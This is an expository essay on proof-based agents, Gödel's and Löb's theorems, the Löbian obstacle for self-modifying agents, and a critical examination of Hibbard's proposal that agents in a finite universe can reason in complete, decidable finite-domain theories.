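# Self-reference in bounded agents: finite-domain theories in place of Peano arithmetic

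## Agents that act on proofs, and the theorems that limit them

A proof-based agent is a computer program that takes an action only after finding a formal proof that the action meets a stated criterion, such as achieving a goal or doing no harm. Researchers use such agents as a simplified model of a very cautious AI system. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 and Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 limit what a system of axioms can prove about its own proofs, and these limits affect a proof-based agent when it has to reason about itself or about another agent built the same way. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed in 2014 and 2015 that an agent with finite memory in a finite world could avoid these limits by reasoning in a theory about finitely many objects. To judge that proposal, one needs to know what the theorems state, what they assume, and how they limit the agent.

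### How the agent comes to reason about itself

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a simple agent with a fallback policy that sets a default action for every observation, such as doing nothing. A component called the suggester may propose another action, along with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid. Otherwise it takes the default. The suggester can be very clever and quite untrustworthy, because a proposal without a valid proof has no effect.

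When an agent's actions are things like moving a robot arm, its proofs concern the outside world. But an agent can also rewrite its own code or build a successor, and a proof that this is a good idea has to cover what the new program will do later. Older formal models leave this out. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent, assumes that its future versions will choose well.

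An agent may also have to reason about itself when it isn't building anything, because the payoff of an action may depend on what the agent does next, or on what another program predicts it will do. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of such problems, argues that any agent that is part of its environment must normally reason about itself as one more physical system, made of parts that can change. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, is interested in Löb's theorem for the same reason, according to Patrick LaVictoire in MIRI's *New report* (2015). The theorem illustrates the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

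### Theories, proofs and models

A formal language consists of symbols and a grammar that determines which strings of symbols are sentences. A theory is a set of axioms in such a language, together with everything provable from them. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed rule of inference. Gödel's theorems concern theories whose axioms an algorithm can recognise. For these theories, an algorithm can also check any proposed proof line by line.

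A model supplies the meaning. It is a domain of objects plus an interpretation of the symbols under which all the axioms are true. Three properties of theories matter for the agent:

- A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence whatsoever, so an agent that used one could justify any action.
- A theory is sound if it proves only statements that are true in the intended model.
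- A theory is complete if it proves or refutes every sentence of its language.

Suppose a language has names for two valves, *a* and *b*, and one predicate, "open". The theory whose only axiom is "*a* is open" is consistent. It is incomplete because it neither proves nor disproves "*b* is open". If valve *a* is actually closed, the theory is also unsound, even though it contains no contradiction. Soundness, unlike consistency, depends on the world the symbols describe. So a consistent theory can be unsound, although every sound theory is consistent.

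### Peano arithmetic and the coding of proofs

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers, "first-order" meaning that "for all" and "there exists" range over numbers and not over sets of numbers. Its language has a symbol for zero, one for the successor of a number (the next number), and symbols for addition and multiplication. In words, the axioms that Cheng (2020), in *Current Research on Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, lists are these:

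- Different numbers have different successors.
- Zero is not the successor of any number.
- Adding zero to *x* gives *x*.
- Adding the successor of *y* to *x* gives the successor of *x* + *y*.
- Multiplying *x* by zero gives zero.
- Multiplying *x* by the successor of *y* gives *x* × *y* + *x*.
- Induction: if zero has a property, and the successor of every number with the property has it too, then all numbers have it.

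Induction is an infinite family of axioms, one for each property that a formula of the language can express. An algorithm can recognise these axioms, so proof checking remains mechanical.

PA's two axioms about successors, that zero is not a successor and that different numbers have different successors, rule out a finite domain. In a finite domain, repeatedly taking successors from zero must eventually lead back to an earlier object. If the first repeated object is zero, then zero is a successor, which violates the first axiom. If it is any other object, then two different numbers share a successor, which violates the second.

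PA has no symbols for "formula" or "proof", so Gödel expressed these notions by coding formulas and proofs as numbers. Each symbol gets a number, say 1 for the zero sign and 3 for the equals sign. The formula "0 = 0" is then the sequence 1, 3, 1, which can be packed into a single number by using its entries as exponents of successive primes: 2¹ × 3³ × 5¹ = 270. Since every number has only one factorisation into primes, 270 determines the formula. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so the same method turns a whole proof into one (enormous) number.

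Checking a proof becomes a calculation with numbers, which PA can express. The formula Proof(*p*, *x*) holds exactly when *p* codes a PA proof of the formula with code *x*. For a sentence *A* with code *x*, Prov(*A*) is the statement "there exists a *p* such that Proof(*p*, *x*)", which means that *A* is provable in PA. The arithmetic sentence Con(PA), which is the negation of Prov(0 = 1), expresses the consistency of PA. Prov sets no upper limit on *p*, so it covers proofs of any length.

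### Gödel's two theorems

Let *T* be any theory that contains PA and whose axioms an algorithm can recognise.

**First incompleteness theorem.** If *T* is consistent, then *T* is incomplete: its language has a sentence that *T* neither proves nor refutes.

**Second incompleteness theorem.** If *T* is consistent, then *T* does not prove Con(*T*).

Gödel's first theorem originally assumed ω-consistency, which is slightly stronger than consistency. A theory violates ω-consistency if it proves that some number has a property but also proves separately that 0 lacks it, that 1 lacks it, and so on for every number. J. Barkley Rosser showed in 1936 that consistency alone is enough.

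Gödel's proof uses the diagonal lemma. For any property the language can express, the lemma gives a sentence that *T* proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself has that property. For unprovability, this gives a sentence *G* such that *T* proves "*G* if and only if not Prov(*G*)", where Prov now refers to proofs in *T*.

Suppose *T* proves *G*. Then some number codes that proof, and *T* can verify the code by calculation, so *T* proves Prov(*G*). But *T* also derives not Prov(*G*) from *G*, so *T* is inconsistent. A consistent *T* therefore does not prove *G*. Now suppose *T* refutes *G*. Then *T* proves that some number codes a proof of *G*. But no number does, and *T* proves this for each number in turn. ω-consistency excludes this combination. An ω-consistent *T* therefore neither proves nor refutes *G*. Reasoning outside *T*, we can see that *G* is true, because it is equivalent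 to its own unprovability and has no proof.

The second theorem comes from carrying out the first half of this argument inside *T*. *T* can prove "if *T* is consistent, then *G*" (Detlefsen 1998, *Gödel's theorems*). If *T* also proved Con(*T*), it would prove *G*, which a consistent *T* cannot do.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that these results, which people often overstate, concern provability in one particular system. Any statement that *T* leaves open can be proved in some other theory, if only one that takes it as an axiom, and for many theories mathematicians have perfectly good consistency proofs that use methods from outside the theory. The agent can't rely on such proofs, because it acts only on proofs in its own theory.

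The second theorem also gives a sharper example than the two valves of how a theory can be consistent but unsound. If PA is consistent, it remains consistent when we add the axiom "PA is inconsistent", since otherwise PA would prove Con(PA). But the new axiom is false. Suppose a program searches through all the proofs in PA and halts if it finds one of 0 = 1, and a valve closes when the program halts. The enlarged theory proves that the valve will close, but it never does.

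An agent whose successor uses a merely consistent theory can thus end up waiting for things that never happen. Consistency is enough for claims of a simpler form. If a consistent theory that contains PA proves that every number has some mechanically checkable property, then every number has it. "The reactor does not overheat at any time step" can have this form if a computation can check each time step. But by the second incompleteness theorem, the agent cannot even prove that its own theory is consistent.

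### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the mirror image of Gödel's sentence: what follows if a sentence is equivalent to its own provability? Löb's answer covers much more than Henkin's question. For any sentence *A*:

**Löb's theorem.** If PA proves "if Prov(*A*), then *A*", then PA proves *A*.

The same holds for every theory *T* of the kind above, with provability in *T* in place of provability in PA.

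Everything that PA proves about the natural numbers is true, so "if *A* is provable, then *A*" is true for every *A*. Yet PA can prove this conditional only when it also proves *A*, and then the conditional is of no use. The discussion of LaVictoire's note *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* gives an example. Because 2 + 2 = 5 is false, "if 2 + 2 = 5 were provable, then 2 + 2 = 5" amounts to "2 + 2 = 5 is not provable". If PA proved that, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 2 + 2 = 5.

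The proof uses three facts about provability, the derivability conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* states as follows:

- D1: if PA proves *A*, then PA proves Prov(*A*).
- D2: PA proves that if Prov(*A* → *B*) and Prov(*A*), then Prov(*B*).
- D3: PA proves that if Prov(*A*), then Prov(Prov(*A*)).

Assume that PA proves Prov(*A*) → *A*. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence *B* that PA proves equivalent to "Prov(*B*) → *A*". Within PA, suppose Prov(*B*). The equivalence, D1 and D2 give Prov(Prov(*B*) → *A*), and D3 gives Prov(Prov(*B*)). By D2, these give Prov(*A*), and *A* follows by the opening assumption. So PA proves Prov(*B*) → *A*, which is equivalent to *B*, and therefore PA proves *B*. By D1, PA also proves Prov(*B*), and so it proves *A*.

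When *A* is 0 = 1, the conditional "if Prov(0 = 1), then 0 = 1" is Con(PA), and Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Löb's theorem thus extends Gödel's restriction from consistency to soundness for each individual sentence. The agent cannot assume that its proofs of a sentence are reliable unless it has already proved that sentence.

### The Löbian obstacle

In their MIRI paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for self-modifying agents. They model agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn, so the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. The most straightforward way to set this up fails.

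Let agent 1 reason in a theory *T* that contains PA. It considers building agent 2, which will take an action *b* only after finding a proof, in a theory *T′*, that *b* is safe. Agent 1 can read agent 2's program, and would like to argue in three steps:

1. If agent 2 takes action *b*, then *T′* proves that *b* is safe.
2. If *T′* proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe.
3. Therefore every action that agent 2 takes is safe.

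*T* can prove step 1, which is a fact about source code. The argument fails at step 2. If *T′* is the same theory as *T*, then by Löb's theorem *T* proves step 2 for a given *b* only if *T* already proves that *b* is safe. Agent 1 needs step 2 for every action that agent 2 might consider, including the dangerous ones, which no sound theory proves safe. A stronger *T′* does not help, because every proof in *T* is then also a proof in *T′*. Trust in *T′* would therefore imply trust in *T*, and Löb's theorem applies as before.

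Agent 1 has to reason about agent 2's actions in general, because its successor is supposed to respond to observations that agent 1 has not made, and preferably to think better than agent 1 does. Agent 1 could in principle work out in advance what agent 2 will do in each situation and prove each action safe, but that would defeat the purpose of having a successor.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, gives a simpler case that involves no rewriting. A machine may perform an action only after it has verified a sentence *A*. To save time, it builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the machine's own theory, and the assistant reports that it has proved *A*. The machine still cannot act, because it cannot infer *A* from the fact that *A* is provable. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it has already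 established that the check will succeed, and it cannot do this if the proof is astronomically long.

One can patch Weaver's example by letting the machine act on Prov(*A*) as well as on *A*, but this fix is limited. Let *A*(*n*) be the statement that *n* does not code a proof of 0 = 1. The machine can prove that for every *n*, *A*(*n*) is provable. If *n* codes no such proof, a calculation proves *A*(*n*). If *n* does code one, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything. But the machine cannot prove that *A*(*n*) holds for every *n*, because that would amount to proving its own theory consistent.

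A blunter remedy is to add an axiom scheme to *T* stating that whatever the extended theory proves is true. By Gödel's second theorem, the extended theory is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate how this would affect an agent's behaviour with an example they call the procrastination paradox. An agent's goal is for a button to be pressed at some time, no matter when. It reasons that if it does not press the button now, at the next step it will either press it or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. Since it trusts its own proofs, it concludes that the button will be pressed either way and that it can wait. The same reasoning works at every later step, so the button is never pressed. An agent that reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot trust itself in this way, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the obstacle to self-trust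 is useful here, and that any way around it must avoid bringing the paradox back.

An agent can prove its successor trustworthy if the successor uses a weaker theory from a suitable chain. Let *T*₀ be ZFC, and let each *T*ₙ₊₁ be *T*ₙ plus the axioms that whatever *T*ₙ proves is true. An agent that uses *T*₇ can then trust a successor that uses *T*₆, which can trust one that uses *T*₅, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent uses *T*₀ and can justify no further rewrite by this argument. Each generation also proves less than the one before. Starting from an infinite index does not remove the limit, because every strictly descending sequence of ordinals (which extend the counting numbers past infinity) is finite.

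How much the obstacle matters outside logic is debatable. Fallenstein and Soares admit that formal proof is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they defend the model because proof is the natural tool for reasoning about source code, and a successor consists of source code. They also point out that one attempt to avoid the obstacle by replacing proofs with probabilities ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. By contrast, Demski's *Understanding Trust* (2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not block agents that reason probabilistically, and sketches first positive results for agents that maximise expected utility.

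The limits also depend on the theory that the agent uses. Gödel's theorems need a certain amount of arithmetic. A fragment of PA without induction is enough for the first, while the standard proofs of the second need somewhat more. The theorems do not apply to some theories below that level. The arithmetic of addition without multiplication is complete, and an algorithm can decide every sentence in it. The same is true of Alfred Tarski's theory of the real numbers, which has both addition and multiplication.

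PA describes infinitely many numbers, and its provability formula ranges over proofs of every length. A computer with fixed memory has only finitely many states and can store only finitely many proofs. If its world is finite too, does it need a theory to which Gödel's and Löb's theorems apply?

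## What a theory with a finite model is

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argues that an agent in a finite world can reason in a finite-domain theory, one whose axioms fix a single model with finitely many objects. Such a theory is consistent, complete and decidable. A theory is decidable if it has a decision procedure, an algorithm that determines in finitely many steps whether the theory proves any given sentence of its language. Peano arithmetic, if it is consistent, is neither complete nor decidable.

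Axioms can only determine how the objects in a model relate to each other, not what the objects are. Two models are isomorphic if we can pair off their objects so that all the functions and predicates match. Axioms "fix" a model when all their models are isomorphic. The same sentences are true in isomorphic models, so the choice between them makes no difference to what the agent can prove.

### The three-element field

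Hibbard's example has the domain {0, 1, 2}. To add or multiply two of these numbers, one takes the ordinary sum or product and keeps the remainder after division by 3. For example, 2 + 2 = 1, because 4 leaves remainder 1. These operations make the domain a field, so one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero) under the usual laws.

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
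| **1** | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 0 | 1 |

| × | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **1** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **2** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The axioms simply write this down:

- Every object is 0, 1 or 2: for all *x*, *x* = 0 or *x* = 1 or *x* = 2.
- The three are different: 0 ≠ 1, 0 ≠ 2 and 1 ≠ 2.
- Nine equations give the sums, from 0 + 0 = 0 to 2 + 2 = 1.
- Nine equations give the products, from 0 × 0 = 0 to 2 × 2 = 1.

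Any model of these axioms has exactly three objects, and the equations determine both operations on them, so all the models are isomorphic. The first two axioms are both necessary for this. Without "every object is 0, 1 or 2", a field with nine elements satisfies the remaining axioms, and it contains an *x* with *x* × *x* = 2, which the three-element field does not. Without the inequalities, the axioms hold in a domain with a single object named by 0, 1 and 2, where 0 = 1 is true.

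The theory also contradicts PA, because 2 + 1 = 0 makes zero a successor. Gödel's and Löb's theorems, as stated above, apply to theories that contain PA, so they do not apply here.

Now take the sentence "for every *x* there is a *y* with *x* + *y* = 0", which means that every object has a negative. Quantifier elimination over a finite domain replaces "for all" by a list of cases joined by "and", and "there exists" by a list joined by "or". Here it produces nine equations:

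(0 + 0 = 0 or 0 + 1 = 0 or 0 + 2 = 0)
and (1 + 0 = 0 or 1 + 1 = 0 or 1 + 2 = 0)
and (2 + 0 = 0 or 2 + 1 = 0 or 2 + 2 = 0).

According to the addition table, the sums in the first line are 0, 1 and 2, those in the second are 1, 2 and 0, and those in the third are 2, 0 and 1. The only true equations are therefore 0 + 0 = 0, 1 + 2 = 0 and 2 + 1 = 0. Each line contains one of them, so each line is true, and so is the whole sentence.

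If we swap the quantifiers, we get "there is a *y* such that for every *x*, *x* + *y* = 0". This expands into the same nine equations, but now "and" joins the three equations for each *y*, and "or" joins the three groups. Every group contains two false equations, so the sentence is false.

### Why the same steps settle every sentence

The procedure for an arbitrary sentence is as follows:

1. Expand the quantifiers one at a time, starting from the outside, until none remain.
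2. Work out compound expressions with the tables. For example, (1 + 2) × 2 becomes 0 × 2, which becomes 0.
3. Mark each equation true if it has the same name on both sides, and false if the names differ.
4. Combine these values by the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not".

The first step ends because a sentence has only finitely many quantifiers, and expanding one leaves three copies, each with one fewer quantifier. The result is in propositional calculus, the logic of "and", "or" and "not" without quantifiers. Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, relies on this reduction for his claim that an agent's theory of a finite environment is decidable, consistent and complete. A program can check a sentence without writing out the whole expansion. Väänänen, in *A Short Course on Finite Model Theory*, checks a sentence of the form "for all *x* there is a *y*" with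 two nested loops and a look-up for each pair.

This shows that an algorithm can decide whether a sentence is true in the model. To show that the theory is complete, we also need to turn the evaluation into a proof from the axioms. If a formula φ(*x*) holds for all *x*, logic alone gives φ(0), φ(1) and φ(2). Conversely, if these three hold, the axiom that every object is 0, 1 or 2 gives φ(*x*) for all *x*. The argument for "there exists" is similar. The remaining steps use the table equations and the three inequalities, which are also axioms. An evaluation that ends in "true" can therefore be written as a proof of the sentence, and one that ends in "false" as a proof of its negation. So the theory is complete, and the procedure decides which sentences it proves.

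Hibbard derives all three properties from the fact that every sentence is equivalent to "true" or to "false", but this doesn't establish consistency, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including those equivalences. The theory is consistent because it has a model. All the axioms are true in the two tables above, and the rules of inference derive only true sentences from true ones. Since 0 = 1 is false in the tables, the theory can't prove it.

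The textbook *A Mathematical Introduction to Logic* proves that truth is decidable in any finite model, whatever its size and whether or not it involves arithmetic, if the language has finitely many symbols. Its worked example has four objects and arrows from 1 to 2, 2 to 1, 2 to 3 and 3 to itself. The sentence "every object that an arrow points to has an arrow to itself" is false, because an arrow points to object 1, which has no arrow to itself. Because a finite domain has only finitely many subsets, the method also covers quantifiers over sets of objects, which first-order logic does not allow.

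The textbook also gives a second decision procedure, in which an algorithm lists all the proofs from the axioms until it finds a proof of the sentence or of its negation. It will eventually find one because the theory is complete. This argument needs axioms that fix the model, and a single sentence is always enough. Väänänen constructs it for a model with *n* objects by writing "there are *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ such that", then every basic fact that holds among them, the negation of every basic fact that fails, and finally "everything is one of these". Any other model of the sentence must contain *n* objects with the same pattern of facts and nothing else, so it is isomorphic to the original. The University of Washington's lecture course *Finite Model Theory* (2025) gives an example with three points and arrows from *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *y*. The sentence affirms these three arrows, denies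 the other six, and requires exactly three points.

The sentence needs a variable for each object. Thomas (1986), in *Theories with finitely many models*, points out that formulas with a fixed number of variables cannot tell all finite models apart.

### An agent with eight states

We can apply this to an agent by taking the possible states of its world as the objects. Suppose the agent is in a room with a door that is either open or shut, and its memory holds a number from 0 to 3. Its world then has 4 × 2 = 8 possible states. At each step, if the memory is 3, the agent presses a button, which toggles the door and resets the memory to 0. Otherwise the agent does not press the button, the memory rises by 1, and the door stays as it is.

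The language has eight names, such as "2-open", a function symbol *next* for the state one step later, and a predicate *Press*. The axioms are:

- Every object is one of the eight states, and no two of the eight are equal (28 inequalities).
- Eight equations describe the transitions. For example, *next*(2-open) = 3-open and *next*(3-open) = 0-shut.
- *Press* holds of 3-open and 3-shut, and fails for each of the other six states.

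We want to prove that from every state the agent presses within four steps, counting the present step as the first. In the formal language, this is: for every *s*, *Press*(*s*) or *Press*(*next*(*s*)) or *Press*(*next*(*next*(*s*))) or *Press*(*next*(*next*(*next*(*s*)))). Eliminating the quantifier gives eight starting states with four conditions each, so there are 8 × 4 = 32 checks. Each row below begins with a different starting state, and bold type marks the states in which the agent presses:

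| Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-open | 1-open | 2-open | **3-open** |
| 1-open | 2-open | **3-open** | 0-shut |
| 2-open | **3-open** | 0-shut | 1-shut |
| **3-open** | 0-shut | 1-shut | 2-shut |
| 0-shut | 1-shut | 2-shut | **3-shut** |
| 1-shut | 2-shut | **3-shut** | 0-open |
| 2-shut | **3-shut** | 0-open | 1-open |
| **3-shut** | 0-open | 1-open | 2-open |

Every row has a press, so the theory proves the sentence. If we replace "four steps" with "three steps", the last column drops out and the rows that start from 0-open and 0-shut no longer contain a press, so the theory proves the negation of the new sentence.

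The theory can also express claims about the future that have no time limit, such as "from every state, the door will be shut at some point". There are only eight states, so by the ninth step the agent must have returned to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself. Anything that will ever happen therefore happens within the first eight steps, so we can write the claim as eight cases joined by "or". Checking it for every starting state takes at most 64 look-ups and shows that it is true.

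The agent's memory is part of the state, so these proofs are about the agent's own future behaviour, and they do not assume that whatever is provable is true. But we did the checks from outside the agent, and an agent with four memory values could not store this table. The proofs also depend on the axioms describing the real mechanism correctly. If the button sometimes sticks, the theory is still consistent, complete and decidable, but it is unsound, and the real agent may not behave as the theory proves it will.

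### Notions that are easy to confuse with it

**Axioms that have a finite model but do not fix it.** The general axioms for fields are true in the three-element field, so they are consistent, but they are also true in many other fields. The sentence 1 + 1 = 0 is true in the two-element field and false in the three-element field, so the axioms neither prove nor refute it. Julia Robinson showed in 1949 that no algorithm decides which sentences follow from them. Hibbard's statement that truth is decidable "in any theory with a finite model" is right about truth in that model, but it carries over to provability only if the axioms fix the model.

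An agent could also know how many states there are without knowing all the transitions. Suppose we delete the axiom *next*(3-open) = 0-shut. The state after 3-open can then be any of the eight, so the axioms have eight different models. The agent still presses within four steps in all of them, because it has to reach memory 3 before the missing transition matters. But if 3-open leads back to 0-open, the door can stay open forever. The theory is now incomplete, because it neither proves nor refutes that the door will be shut at some point. It is still decidable, since an algorithm can check each of the eight models.

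The same method works whenever the size is fixed and the language is finite, but the number of models grows quickly. Three objects and one two-place predicate allow 2⁹ = 512 models. Programs that look for finite models usually translate the problem into propositional logic instead of checking the models one by one. Baumgartner, Fuchs and colleagues warn in *Computing Finite Models by Reduction to Function-Free Clause Logic* that the resulting formulas may become very large.

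Some sentences are true in all finite models but false for the natural numbers. One is "if different objects always have different successors, then every object is a successor", which fails for the natural numbers because zero is not a successor. An algorithm can decide which sentences are true in any given finite model, but Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide which sentences are true in all of them. No algorithm can even list exactly these sentences, so, as the University of Washington course points out, no computable set of axioms has exactly these sentences as its consequences. This matters for an agent that knows its world is finite but does not know its size.

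A theory can have finitely many axioms and no finite model. Robinson arithmetic has seven axioms, which are those of PA without induction plus the axiom that every number except zero is a successor. Gödel's first theorem applies to it. Even a single axiom can rule out all finite models. An example from the Washington course states that no object is below itself, and that for every object *x* there is an object *u* such that *x* and everything below *x* are below *u*. If we start with any object and keep choosing such a *u* for the latest one, each new object has all the earlier ones below it. It therefore can't be one of them, so the domain must be infinite.

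Using a strong theory with a limit on proof length is different from using a finite-domain theory. Suppose an agent reasons in PA but only considers proofs of up to a million symbols. It can find only finitely many theorems, but those theorems are still about infinitely many numbers. They also don't form a theory in the usual sense, because some of their consequences are missing. The agent may have a proof of *A* and a proof of "if *A* then *B*", both just under the limit, while every proof of *B* is too long. A finite-domain theory has finitely many objects but infinitely many theorems, and its proofs can be any length. For example, the theory of the three-element field includes 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 and so on. A limit on proof length also doesn't by itself avoid Löb's theorem. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves a version of it for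 systems with limited memory and processing speed.

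## Hibbard's argument, premise by premise

The results about finite models are pure logic and would hold in any world. Hibbard's further claim is that our own world is finite, so an agent in it needs nothing stronger. He made the argument in one section of a short conference paper in 2014 and expanded it in his book a year later. It has five steps:

1. The universe can hold only finitely many bits of information.
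2. So there are only finitely many possible agents, environments, histories and policies. A history is the sequence of an agent's actions and observations, and a policy is a rule that gives an action for every history.
3. Any claim that an action will achieve the agent's goal is a claim about these objects.
4. A theory of these objects has a finite model, so it is consistent, complete and decidable.
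5. Such a theory cannot express its own consistency, so Gödel's second theorem does not apply to it.

The agent can therefore work out how to reach its goal without PA, and it avoids the Löbian obstacle. In the book, Hibbard calls this the ethical choice, because designing AI systems that help people is hard enough without the complications of infinite sets.

Step 4 is a theorem, provided that the axioms really do fix a finite model. The other steps need more defence.

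### How much information the universe can hold

Hibbard takes his limit from Seth Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe*, which estimates how much information the universe could store and process. A system with 2ⁿ distinguishable quantum states can store *n* bits. Lloyd first imagines turning all matter into radiation, which would maximise its entropy and so its number of available states. This gives about 10⁹⁰ bits. To include gravity, he assumes the holographic principle, under which the information in a region cannot exceed the area of the region's boundary, measured in squares whose sides are one Planck length (about 10⁻³⁵ metres). This raises the total to about 10¹²⁰ bits.

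The larger figure grows with the square of the universe's age. In a trillion years the universe will be about 73 times its current age, and 73² is about 5,300, so the limit will be roughly 5 × 10¹²³ bits. That is still below the 10¹²⁴ bits that Hibbard allows.

Hibbard's claim that "well-confirmed physics" justifies a finite limit is too strong. Lloyd warns that an accurate count of the information in gravity requires a full quantum theory of gravity, which physicists still don't have. Witten (2026), in *An Observer in de Sitter Space, and Rereading Everett*, also puts the entropy of the cosmological horizon at about 10¹²⁰, assuming that the universe is entering a phase of steady exponential expansion. Entropy is supposed to count states. Physicists can count them for some black holes, but they have no satisfying equivalent for the cosmological horizon. Witten's definition of entropy leaves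 out the total number of states because that number is infinite in quantum field theory.

*Matrix Multiverses Meet Multiple Mythologies* (2026) gives Hibbard more support. It reports that most physicists believe such a universe has finite entropy, and that two of its authors went on to postulate a finite number of independent quantum states. So Hibbard's first premise is respectable but not established.

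Finitely many bits also don't quite give finitely many states. A quantum system that stores one bit has two states that a measurement can reliably tell apart, but also a continuous range of superpositions of them. Hibbard gets a finite list by limiting probabilities and utilities to as many values as the universe could represent, which amounts to rounding. This seems harmless for an agent whose sensors and memory register only finitely many values.

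Lloyd's limit applies to the universe inside the particle horizon, the region from which signals could have reached us since the Big Bang. *Emergent biological principles and the computational properties of the universe*, which draws on Lloyd's calculation, uses "the universe" in a similar sense and leaves open whether space as a whole is finite. An infinite space beyond the horizon would have little effect on Hibbard's argument, because the agent can neither observe it nor act on it. The growth of the horizon is more of a problem, because the limit increases with the square of time. It is finite on any given date but grows without bound over all time. Hibbard deals with this by considering only a trillion years.

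Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, offer a way to do without this cut-off. Dark energy drives the accelerating expansion of the universe. If its density is constant, distant matter eventually recedes too fast for anyone to reach it and bring back its energy. In their simplest model, an observer can collect at most 1/64 of the energy now inside the horizon. The horizon also emits radiation at a fixed temperature, and processing a bit at that temperature requires a minimum amount of energy. Dividing the collectable energy by this minimum gives a limit of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits for the observer's entire future, even if that future is infinitely long. An agent that has to process at least one bit per step would then have a finite history without an imposed final date.

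But dark energy may not be constant. *Gibbons-Hawking Entropy and BMN Strings* (2025) treats a constant as the simplest and most likely option, despite hints of change from DESI, a large galaxy survey. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, reports growing doubts among cosmologists and quotes the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" by the newer results. The horizon's entropy is inversely proportional to the cosmological constant, so the limit would grow without end if dark energy faded completely. Schilling also mentions a remote possibility that the universe will collapse, in which case Lloyd's formulas suggest that total computation would still be finite.

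Hibbard's fallback is to pick a finite number much larger than 10¹²⁴. This is fair, since the logic works for any fixed size, but the number then comes from the designers, who have to hope it is large enough. Later in the book, Hibbard grants that the laws of physics are not settled and that we do not even know the proper mathematical framework for describing the state of the world.

### Histories and policies that do not fit

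With 10¹²⁴ bits, the universe has at most *S* = 2^(10¹²⁴) possible states. Hibbard puts the number of time steps in a trillion years at 5 × 10⁶¹, counting one step per Planck time of about 10⁻⁴³ seconds. (The division gives about 3 × 10⁶², but nothing turns on this.) An action or an observation can have at most *S* different values. The other limits follow by counting:

- A history contains one action and one observation per step, which makes 10⁶² entries. So there are at most *H* = *S*^(10⁶²) histories.
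- A policy assigns one of *S* actions to each history, so there are at most *S*^*H* policies.
- An environment is a table of probabilities for what happens next in each state after each action. The table has finitely many cells and each cell has at most *S* possible values, so the number of environments is finite too.
- A program has to fit into memory, so there are at most *S* programs.

All these numbers are finite, which is all step 4 requires, but the universe could not store even one full history or one policy. Each entry in a history can need 10¹²⁴ bits, so a full history of 10⁶² entries needs 10⁶² × 10¹²⁴ = 10¹⁸⁶ bits. The universe would have to be 10⁶² times larger to store it. A policy needs 10¹²⁴ bits for each of the *H* histories, and *H* is 2^(10¹⁸⁶).

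These are upper limits, since no real observation carries as much information as the whole universe. If actions and observations are single bits, a trillion-year history takes up only 10⁶² bits and fits easily, but policies still don't fit. Each step has four possible combinations of action and observation, so there are 4²⁰⁶, or about 10¹²⁴, different histories of 206 steps. A table that lists one action for each history would fill the universe.

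The theory therefore ranges over objects that the universe cannot hold. This weakens one of Hibbard's reasons for rejecting PA. If infinitely many numbers are superfluous because the universe is finite, a policy with 2^(10¹⁸⁶) entries seems superfluous too. The logical reason is unaffected, since a finite-domain theory is consistent, complete and decidable even if its objects are too large to exist. *Embedded Agency* notes that models which place the agent outside its environment require the agent to be larger than the environment. An agent that stored its theory as tables would have the same problem.

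Hibbard's count of programs suggests that the theory could be repaired by quantifying over programs instead of policies. An agent can only follow a policy that some program in its memory computes, and there are at most *S* such programs. The repaired theory would leave out only the policies that no agent could carry out, and each of its objects would fit into the universe. It could also replace whole histories with states and transitions between them, as in the example of the agent with eight states.

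### Goals without a deadline

A world with finitely many states can still have an infinite history. A lamp with two states, on and off, could flash forever. In the 2014 paper, Hibbard adds a limit on the length of histories as a separate assumption, which he calls reasonable. There is a last time step *T*, and the agent assigns no value to anything after it.

The cut-off hardly matters for an agent that maximises utility. Hibbard's agent discounts the future by multiplying each step's utility by a factor below 1 for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, utility after step 1,000 makes up at most 0.004 per cent of the greatest possible total.

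The cut-off can matter a great deal for a goal that the agent has to prove. "The reactor never overheats" becomes "the reactor does not overheat before *T*", and a plan that leads to a meltdown just after *T* satisfies the second goal. The cut-off also changes goals of the form "at some time". With a last time step, the procrastination paradox of Fallenstein and Soares disappears because the agent cannot put off pressing its button beyond *T*, though it might still wait a trillion years.

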